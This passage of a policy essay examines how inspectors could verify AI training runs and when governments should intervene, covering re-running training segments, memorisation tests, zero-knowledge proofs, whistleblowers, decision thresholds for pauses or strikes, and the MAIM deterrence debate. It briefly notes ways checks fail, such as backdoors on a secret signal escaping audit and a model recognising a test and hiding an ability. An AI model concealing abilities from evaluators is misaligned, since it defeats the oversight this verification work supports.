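An honest segment gives a small error, and the inspector rejects anything above a chosen tolerance.

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the inspector has to rely on samples. If a developer has fabricated a fraction *s* of the segments and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

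1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a tenth of a record's segments are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only one in a thousand is false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a mostly invented record but poor at exposing a brief addition to an otherwise honestly reported run.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation and that an inspector can apply to every segment. A model briefly remembers the examples it has just been trained on better than other text. If the developer trained on the listed data, this effect should appear at the next checkpoint and then fade. The team tried the test on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The test exposed records that spliced two runs together, records with invented checkpoints between two real ones, and records that listed data the model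 was not trained on. Checking 1% of the examples added about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, not counting any segments the inspector re-ran.

The memory test cannot detect data that the developer left off the list, because the inspector does not know what to test for. Re-running segments of the training can detect it, but only if the inspector picks an affected segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape detection, and so could a hidden backdoor that makes a model misbehave on a secret signal.

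In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) dealt with this by checking the run as it happened. Their system records a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step, signs the record, and replays a random 1% of the steps. It detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty when the changes were large enough to affect the model's behaviour. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. However, the experiments used only two chips, and the practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record. Such tampering might be hard for a company but not for a government's cyber agency.

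In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether an inspector could detect tampering with training records from suspicious statistics alone, without re-running any of the training. Statistical checks exposed crude tampering, but only re-running caught fabricated records that copied the statistics of real training. The full method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the inspector trained a complete model for comparison. That is practical for the tiny models in the study, which had at most 500,000 parameters, but not for a large commercial run.

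According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the data and the model's design. But it verifies only the run that the developer declared. It also works least well for reinforcement learning, where the records reveal the most about purpose. The model produces its own examples during training, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply. An inspector could still read the tasks and scoring rules and, if the developer had saved the model's attempts, replay individual updates. It would be harder to prove that the developer had disclosed all the tasks.

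### Purpose in criminal law and arms control

Criminal courts regularly have to infer a defendant's intent without a confession. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes several states of mind. People act *purposely* if they want a result and *knowingly* if they are practically certain it will happen. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who trains a model to attack a power grid acts purposely, while one who continues despite a known 5% risk of catastrophe may be acting recklessly.

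Section 5.01 of the code deals with people who have not yet done any harm. To convict someone of an attempt, the prosecution usually has to prove both a criminal purpose and a "substantial step" towards the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose", so ordinary preparation is not enough. The code's examples include lying in wait for a victim and possessing materials specially designed for the crime or with no lawful use in the circumstances.

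By this standard, 20,000 AI chips provide almost no corroboration, while the simulated power grid provides strong corroboration, especially if it reproduces one country's equipment and the developer has no contract to protect that equipment. Conduct can also reveal more when a company has declared its plans beforehand. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. If a company then ran a banned experiment that it had left out of its plan, an inspector could reasonably infer that it knew the experiment was forbidden.

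The law of attempt does not fit a reckless developer, because it requires a step that corroborates a criminal purpose, and a reckless developer has no such purpose. The closest offence in the code is reckless endangerment, which covers conduct that may put others in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The prosecution must still prove that the risk was unjustifiable. An AI company would probably argue that its safeguards and the benefits of its product justified the risk. A memo recording the risk could show that the company knew about it, but would not by itself prove that the risk was unjustifiable.

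Arms control has faced the same problem with biology, where a vaccine maker and a weapons programme may grow the same bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It has no list of banned agents, so it also covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972. Applying this test means asking what the owner claims to be doing and whether that activity needs this agent in this amount.

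In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients for culturing bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The quantity was evidence of purpose because inspectors could estimate how much medium a hospital needs. Nobody can say how much compute is too much for a chatbot, since companies keep finding commercial uses for more. For AI, the type of training material is a better guide to purpose. For example, a language-learning app has no obvious need for thousands of tasks about disabling industrial safety systems.

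The great weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is that it created no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who worked on a training run can explain what its tasks were for, which managers saw the test results and whether the company kept a second set of records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as one of the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up whistleblower and interview programmes within a year.

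As a model for rewarding informants, Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. As a precedent for interviews, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at a site. Polygraph tests are a poor substitute for corroboration, because scientists have not established that the tests reliably identify liars.

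A larger project is less likely to keep a secret. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87%. With 20 employees, it would be 18%. But real employees do not decide independently, and the managers of a secret project would choose loyal ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. These programmes may also become less useful as AI systems take over research, because fewer people will see what is happening.

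Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted inventing them. A disgruntled engineer or a rival's agent could likewise invent claims about an AI company. An insider's report is much stronger evidence if it leads inspectors to something they can check, such as a particular dataset, an undeclared building or a missing test result. Until then, it justifies questions and perhaps a search.

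### Two laboratories with the same code

Two hypothetical laboratories have 20,000 chips each. One wants to discover drugs and the other to automate AI research. Both pre-train a language model on websites, scientific papers and computer code, using nearly identical software. Both then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to plan experiments, write programs and interpret results.

| Record | Drug laboratory | Automation laboratory | Does it tell them apart? |
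|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | 20,000 chips | 20,000 chips | No |
| Pre-training code and objective | Predict the next fragment of text | The same | No |
| Pre-training data | Websites, papers and code | The same | Hardly |
| General checkpoint tests | Good at science and coding | The same | No |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Predict which molecules will bind to a protein | Make another model learn faster | Yes |
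| Specialised data | Results of chemical and biological tests | Logs of earlier training experiments | Yes |
| What the model may do inside the company | Order laboratory tests | Edit training code and start training runs | Yes |
| Budget and staff | Chemists, suppliers and clinical trials | AI researchers and more chips | Usually |
| Internal forecasts | Number of promising drugs | Share of research done without people | Yes, if honest |

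The records that are easiest for outsiders to check mostly do not distinguish the two laboratories. Re-running a segment of pre-training would confirm that both had described it honestly, but it would not show what either model was for. An inspector learns more from the tasks used later in training and from the permissions each company gives its model.

Even these records become ambiguous if one company does both kinds of work. A drug company might train dozens of small prediction models and use AI agents to improve them, so some of its tasks would look like automated AI research. The inspector would have to ask how much of the work served drug discovery, and whether the improvements were useful only for chemistry or also for AI in general.

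The evidence can also go out of date quickly. The drug laboratory could keep its pre-trained model and replace the chemistry tasks with AI research tasks, without buying any new chips. A one-time inspection would miss the change. Scher suggests keeping auditors permanently inside high-risk companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

The drug laboratory might unintentionally produce a model that can design poisons, and the automation laboratory's model might turn out to be useless. The distinction matters most if a rule forbids automated AI research. Without such a rule, it mainly helps the inspector choose which abilities to test for.

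### When a developer announces its aim

Inspectors can sometimes learn what a company wants to build from its public statements. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A company might exaggerate what it can do, but if its hiring, spending and training tasks fit its stated aim, inspectors have little reason to doubt that it is pursuing that aim.

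People disagree about whether achieving an aim like OpenAI's would be dangerous. Scher worries that a secret project, which now needs both chips and rare experts, will need only chips once AI systems can do the research. Scher and colleagues also fear that AI systems could then improve their successors faster than people could control them. Supporters of automation can answer that the same systems would speed up medicine and AI safety research. Reading more of the company's messages would not settle this argument, but checkpoint tests and the company's experience with earlier systems might help.

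A declared aim therefore doesn't show whether a company intends harm, and it shows intent to build a forbidden system only where a ban exists. It is more relevant to recklessness, because some company heads have publicly described the risks. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

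These statements make it hard for either company to claim that it had never considered a catastrophe. But they concern AI as a whole, including systems other companies might build, rather than the risk of a particular training run. An inspector would still need the developer's risk estimate for that run and its reasons for going ahead.

### Trade secrets and staged records

Companies object that inspection would expose their most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the inspector its data, code and weights, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty risks leaking sensitive information. The objection is weaker when a company's own government inspects it, because that government can punish an official for leaking. It is much stronger when the inspector comes from a rival state, since an inspector who copied the weights would spread the system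 that the inspection was meant to control.

One proposed answer is to re-run the training on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the inspector only hashes, and the full data and weights would never leave the cluster. Another is to use secure areas inside the chips, which could certify that a run had left out a banned dataset without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds these secure areas better suited to tasks on a single chip than to a full frontier run.

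A third possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation gave the claimed result without revealing its private inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can certify a model's output, every step of its training, or a single property such as its score on a test. Proving every step is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step for a modest image-recognition model. At that rate, the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove.

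Liang and colleagues instead prove how a finished checkpoint performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. In their prototype, proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second. This would protect a company's secrets during checkpoint tests, but it would not reveal how or why the company had trained the model. It also would not help if the model recognised the test and hid an ability.

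The other objection is that a dishonest company would prepare harmless records for inspectors and do its real work elsewhere. Hashes deposited during the run make it hard to rewrite the records later. Inspectors can compare the records with evidence the company does not control, such as power readings and the traffic log proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Scher would also compare internal records with the products a company releases.

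None of this would detect small experiments at a secret site. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But a company would probably need a large data centre to use its secret discovery in a large training run. Inspectors monitoring that data centre could search its training code for undeclared methods.

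Inspection may also lead employees to stop making frank forecasts or to discuss them only in person. A government that treated every recorded risk estimate as an admission of guilt would punish the companies that made one. It could reduce this problem by requiring a signed estimate before every large run and penalising companies for omitting or falsifying it, rather than for reporting a high number. A high estimate could still lead to a pause, so managers would have some reason to understate the risk, and inspectors would need to compare each estimate with the test results and staff interviews.

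## Models of when to act on uncertain evidence

An inspector's findings can raise or lower the estimated probability that a training run is dangerous, but an official still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify intervening. A simple rule from decision theory is to intervene when the expected harm from doing nothing is greater than the expected harm from acting. This rule works best for a single authority, such as a government supervising its own developers. It is harder to apply between two rival states, because each reacts to what it expects the other to do.

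### The threshold for one authority

Suppose that a government suspects a run of being dangerous, meaning that it will cause a disaster unless someone stops it. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the probability that the run is dangerous
- *L*, the loss if a dangerous run continues
- *C*, the cost of acting, which the government incurs whether or not the run is dangerous
- *e*, the chance that the action works.

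If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it acts, it incurs *C*, and the disaster still happens if the run is dangerous and the action fails. The expected loss is then *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. Acting is better when

*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *C* < *epL*. The government should therefore act when *p* is higher than

*p*∗ = *C* ÷ (*eL*).

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose *L* is 100 units of harm and *e* is 0.5. A pause order that causes 1 unit of harm then has a threshold of 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, and a missile strike that causes 20 units has a threshold of 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

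The harm from a strike, *C*, includes the people it kills, the work it destroys and the expected harm from retaliation. When *C* is greater than *eL*, the threshold rises above 100%, so no amount of evidence can justify the strike. For example, if a strike does 20 units of harm and has a 15% chance of preventing a loss of 100 units, the threshold is 20 ÷ 15, or 133%.

The 40% figure applies only if the government must choose between a strike and nothing. If it can also order a pause, and the order is just as likely to work, the order is always better because it causes a twentieth as much loss. If instead the strike would work 90% of the time and the order 50%, the strike on its own would have a threshold of 20 ÷ 90, or 22%. But compared with the order, the strike causes 19 more units of loss and averts 40 more units of loss from a dangerous run, so it is the better choice only above 19 ÷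 40, or 47.5%. A foreign state that cannot order a pause would therefore have a much lower threshold for force. This gives rivals a good reason to agree in advance on milder options, such as a right to inspect.

### How evidence changes the probability

The standard way to update a probability is to work with odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. Each new finding multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the finding if the run is dangerous divided by its probability if the run is harmless.

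Suppose that one project in 100 is dangerous, so the odds start at 1 to 99. Investigators then discover that the project has a hidden cluster of chips, which is ten times likelier if the project is dangerous. They also find code for attacking foreign networks, which is five times likelier. The odds become

(1 ÷ 99) × 10 × 5 = 50 ÷ 99,

which is a probability of 50 ÷ 149, or about 34%. That is enough for the pause order but not for the strike.

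| Evidence | Odds of danger | Probability | Pause order (2%) | Strike (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | No | No |
| Hidden cluster | 10 to 99 | 9% | Yes | No |
| Hidden cluster and code | 50 to 99 | 34% | Yes | No |
| The same, with the code counted twice by mistake | 250 to 99 | 72% | Yes | Yes |

One moderately suspicious finding is enough to justify the order, because the evidence only has to double the starting odds. Evidence has to multiply those odds by 66 to justify the strike.

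The last row of the table shows what can go wrong when signals are linked. Suppose two informants report the code, but both heard about it from the same engineer. An analyst who treats their reports as independent multiplies the odds by five twice instead of once, and gets a probability of 72% instead of 34%. The government would then bomb the site because the analyst counted the same evidence twice.

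Signals can be linked even when they come from different sources. The right ratio for the code is how many times more likely it is in a dangerous project with a hidden cluster than in a harmless project with one. Many harmless projects with hidden clusters might be secret work on cyber defence, which needs code for simulating attacks. If the ratio is therefore only 1.5, the final probability is 13%. Multiplying the two original ratios would give 34%, because it would count the project's secrecy twice.

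The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. With the same two findings, the probability is about 5% if one project in 1,000 is dangerous, and 85% if one in ten is. Nobody has a list of past training runs from which to work out the right figure. Two honest governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about a strike, though they would probably still agree about a pause.

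Developers may also change their behaviour once they know what officials look for. If governments start bombing hidden clusters, harmless developers have more reason to hide theirs. If three times as many of them do so, a hidden cluster is only about 3.3 times as likely in a dangerous project as in a harmless one, and the two findings together give a 14% probability that the project is dangerous.

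### When to wait for more evidence

An official can often learn more by waiting, but the chance to act may disappear in the meantime. Suppose that a test next week will show for certain whether a run is dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that the developer puts the run out of reach before then, for instance by copying the weights to a protected site. If *p* is already above the threshold, waiting is better than acting now when

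(1 − *p*)*C* > *pq*(*eL* − *C*).

The left side is the expected benefit of not acting against a harmless run, and the right side is the expected loss from missing the chance to stop a dangerous one.

A *p* of 50% is already above the threshold for a strike, but the government should still wait for the test unless the chance of losing its opportunity to strike is more than 67%. For a pause order, that figure is only 2%. Because a mistaken pause does so little harm, the government should usually order one first and run the test while the developer's machines are idle. The pause may also stop the developer from moving the weights, which would give the government more time to decide on harsher action.

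Real tests are less reliable than this one, which makes waiting less attractive. Evidence is also worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose *p* is 34% and even the most reassuring result would cut the odds to a quarter of their current value. *p* would then fall to 11%, still far above the 2% needed for a pause, so an official would gain nothing by waiting for that result before ordering a pause.

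### When the possible loss is extinction

An obvious objection to the formula is that a large enough loss pushes the threshold almost to zero. If a run could kill all 8 billion people, and a strike with a 50% chance of working would kill 200, the threshold is

200 ÷ (0.5 × 8 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 20 million. Counting future generations would lower it further. A government could then claim to be justified in bombing almost any large data centre. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but gets his victim's wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

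One reply is that a strike can also create a risk of extinction, especially if the target belongs to a nuclear power. Suppose the strike adds a risk *r* that humanity dies out. Its cost is then at least *rL*, and the threshold becomes

*rL* ÷ (*eL*) = *r* ÷ *e*.

The size of the loss cancels out, so the threshold depends on the risk that the strike creates (*r*) and the chance that it works (*e*). If *r* is 0.1% and *e* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2%. That is 40,000 times higher than the previous threshold, but still low enough to permit a strike over a 5% risk.

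In that example, *e* is probably far too high. Destroying one data centre does not prevent extinction if another developer builds the same system a year later, so *e* should reflect how much the strike reduces the chance that anyone ever builds it. If *e* is 1% instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 10%. An attack could even make things worse by driving developers into secret projects with fewer safety checks. In that case *e* is negative, and the formula never supports a strike, however large the loss.

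Another reply is that nobody can tell a risk of one in 20 million from a risk of zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against dismissing the danger altogether. It notes that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, as with viruses before modern medicine. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the risk from advanced AI as negligible, but it concerns AI development as a whole. The probability that one run is dangerous may be much smaller.

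A very low threshold makes more sense as a limit on one's own actions. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near the same level. A developer who cannot show that its run meets Compton's limit may have a good reason not to start. It doesn't follow that a rival may bomb any run whose risk exceeds three in a million. If extinction is at stake, the formula strongly supports mild measures such as demanding information, but the case for a strike still depends on its other consequences.

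### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

When a state acts against a rival, the harm that results depends partly on how the rival responds, and the rival can change its plans if it expects an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the expectation of attack could prevent a race to superintelligence. In their view, a state is in mortal danger if its rival builds superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of it. They therefore expect each state to sabotage any rival project that seems to be heading toward superintelligence, and to hold back its own work because it expects the same treatment. This deterrent is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

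In terms of the formula, they claim that *L* is enormous, *e* is fairly high and *C* is bearable. They think large AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still get at it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss beforehand how a conflict could escalate, from espionage through sabotage to missile strikes and wider hostilities, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972.

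Their main red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

#### Whether anyone could see the red line

Deterrence works only if a rival must cross the red line to reach the dangerous result and others can see it cross. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a red line at an intelligence recursion doesn't reliably meet either condition. Once thousands of automated researchers are at work, outsiders may have very little time to respond. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, doesn't help much, because even developers often can't predict those abilities, and the abilities may improve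 after the main training run.

AI progress may also be too gradual for anyone to say when the line was crossed, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", because a country can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state can't make a credible threat unless it can tell when a rival crosses the red line, and it needs inspections to tell. MIRI would prefer an earlier and more visible limit, such as one on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. This would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least getting them later.

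*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. It also argues that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test them.

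Their example shows that a vague threat can deter, but a national blackout is easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion. Suppose AI systems do 60% of a company's research in one month and 65% in the next. Each monthly report is only slightly more likely to come from a dangerous project than from a harmless one, so it barely changes the odds that the project is dangerous. A rival would have to decide when these small changes had added up to a reason to attack, and the company would have to guess the rival's threshold.

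#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, and chips in different buildings may have different weaknesses. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The essay's author also took part in simulated crises in which the United States and China attacked each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen it halt development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the players' assumptions may have decided the outcome.

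Delaying a disaster can still be useful, but it justifies much less force than preventing one. Suppose that successful sabotage only postpones the disaster, averting a tenth of the loss, or 10 units. With a 50% chance of success, an operation that costs 1 unit is justified only if the probability of disaster is at least 20%, instead of 2%. A strike that costs 20 units can never be justified, because it averts at most 5 units on average. MIRI adds that a state hoping to dominate the world would be unlikely to give up because of a delay. Its rival would then have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

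Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be worthwhile. If states reserve their worst threats for recursion, developers have a reason to choose safer methods. A state that wants to continue anyway must spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. They add that if it refuses inspections and fortifies its data centres, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

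Fortification is weaker evidence of danger than that last point suggests, because a harmless project also has a reason to protect itself once other states have threatened to sabotage it. Rivals who treated every protected data centre as hostile would be responding partly to fear that their own threats had caused.

#### Whether the target would retaliate

Wildeford and Delaney think a country might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They would also have to be very confident that superintelligence was coming and would be decisive, even though training large models still seems normal for a company.

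Wildeford and Delaney also find that MAIM lacks several features that make nuclear deterrence stable, such as knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the attacker's identity doesn't matter, because MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating afterwards. Fear of sabotage may indeed deter a developer that doesn't know who would attack, but sabotage remains risky for the state that carries it out, because the victim may work out who was responsible or blame the wrong country.

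Some of the measures meant to make MAIM safer could also make attacks more common. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks, so that states can avoid using missiles, and remote data centres, so that any missiles kill fewer people. Both reduce the harm an attack does, which also lowers the threshold for attacking. In the earlier example, reducing the harm from 20 units to 5 lowers the threshold from 40% to 10%. Governments would then attack on weaker evidence and hit more harmless projects.

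#### How likely MAIM is to work

Delaney later put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as its rival. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

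0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These figures are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. It would be 48% if each figure were 15 percentage points higher and 11% if each were 15 points lower. The calculation is still helpful because it shows where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks China would never attack a nuclear power rejects the second step, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

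Delaney also separates whether MAIM will happen from whether it is desirable. Its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers make AI safe, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause could accept a considerable risk of war, while someone who expects the safety problems to be easy would not.

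### Preventive war and reassurance

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered how political variables affect the risk of preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, they concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also thought that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, the case that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

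The threshold formula suggests possible reasons for the second conclusion. A country that already has AGI may expect its attacks to succeed more often and may have less to fear from retaliation. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack while the danger was still uncertain, and its opponent would be about to become stronger. If this is right, the leading state could be the more likely aggressor, although MAIM is mainly about attacks by the state that is behind.

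The leading state can try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. In its model, a rival decides whether to attack before the United States gains an overwhelming advantage. The rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* ÷ *V*,

where *p* is the chance that a restrained United States later turns aggressive, *c* is the cost of war and *V* is the rival's loss if the United States uses its advantage. This is the formula for a single authority with *e* set to 1, because the model assumes that a preventive attack always works. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the rival would need twice as high a probability to justify it.

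Promises are weak reassurance because an aggressive government would make them too. Spending money to show good faith has the same problem. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be willing to spend at least as much. In the model, other states therefore can't tell from such spending which kind of state they face. A better method is a penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But this would deter a government that wanted world domination only if it valued the chips more, and that government might be strong enough to take them back.

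Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war, because a rival has several reasons to doubt the danger. It may be unsure whether AI can provide an overwhelming advantage, whether the United States will gain that advantage, and whether the United States would then attack. Suppose the rival puts the chance of each step at 60%, given the ones before. Its estimate of the chance of a US attack is then about 22%, and if its threshold for war is 20%, it attacks. Lowering only the last figure to 50% brings the estimate down to 18%, and the rival waits. Ordinary diplomacy might achieve that, although a change of government could undo it.

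Rendall and colleagues use no formal model, but they discuss how a race could change these quantities. It could leave the United States behind, start a war or cause humanity to lose control of AI. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, particularly while many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each country could believe it would win a war. Existing tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories add to the danger.

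They do not think China is clearly racing to build superintelligence, at least in public. If they are right, the United States may provoke a race by treating China as a competitor in one. They recommend that countries share what they learn about making AI safe, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this knowledge would make a rival's training run less likely to be dangerous, even if the two governments never agreed on inspections.

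Rendall and colleagues also warn of the *unilateralist's curse*. When several actors can each take a risky step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. They discuss this in relation to building superintelligence, but it also applies to attacking a data centre. If five states each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to bomb a harmless run, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. A threshold that seems strict enough for one state may therefore be too low when several states use it.

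### What a model can show without data

No government has records of the dangerous runs it stopped and the ones it missed, so nobody can check whether a 2% or 40% threshold gives good results. Varying the models' inputs can still show which conclusions depend on the exact numbers. For example, the pause order and the strike might each cost between half and twice as much as first assumed, and *e* might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. With *L* at 100, the threshold would then be between 0.6% and 5% for the order and between 12.5% and 100% for the strike.

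The lowest threshold for the strike is higher than the highest one for the order, so a strike needs much stronger evidence even if the estimates contain large errors. Such errors would change the 40% figure, and a government that cited it as a scientific finding would be misleading people.

Writing down numerical estimates can also expose weak arguments for force. A government that wants to bomb a data centre should be able to say how likely it thinks the danger is, how much of that danger the attack would remove and how it expects the other side to respond. Its allies could then ask whether two of the reports behind those estimates came from the same source.

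## Triggers written into draft treaties and laws

Officials cannot enforce a rule requiring them to intervene when the probability of danger exceeds 2%, because they have no agreed way to calculate that probability. People who draft treaties and laws therefore choose triggers that are easier to recognise. A government might intervene because a training run is very large, an AI system has already misbehaved, officials expect a catastrophe, or the developer has not shown that the run is safe.

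The most detailed treaty text is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which no government has adopted. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in July 2026. California's government published recommendations for new state powers in November 2026. The European Union's AI Act has been law since 2024.

| Text | What sets it off | Standard of proof | Who decides | Does it reach training before release? | Appeal |
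|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, training limits | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | An estimate of FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes | Complaint to a US-Chinese council |
| Draft treaty, Article XII | Forbidden work aimed at superintelligence | "Credible evidence" | Any member state | Yes | Council review afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that "has occurred" | None stated | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Doubtful | Reconsideration, then a federal court |
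| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Compelling evidence | State officials | Yes | Courts, while the order stays in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Systemic risk or a breach of the Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Mostly not | EU courts |

### Limits on size

Under the draft treaty, anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Before a larger run, the developer's government must give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must then both be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

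The treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many are public, so the treaty is meant only to limit how much anyone improves them.

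Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they propose numerical limits instead. They compare these limits to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" tests would have.

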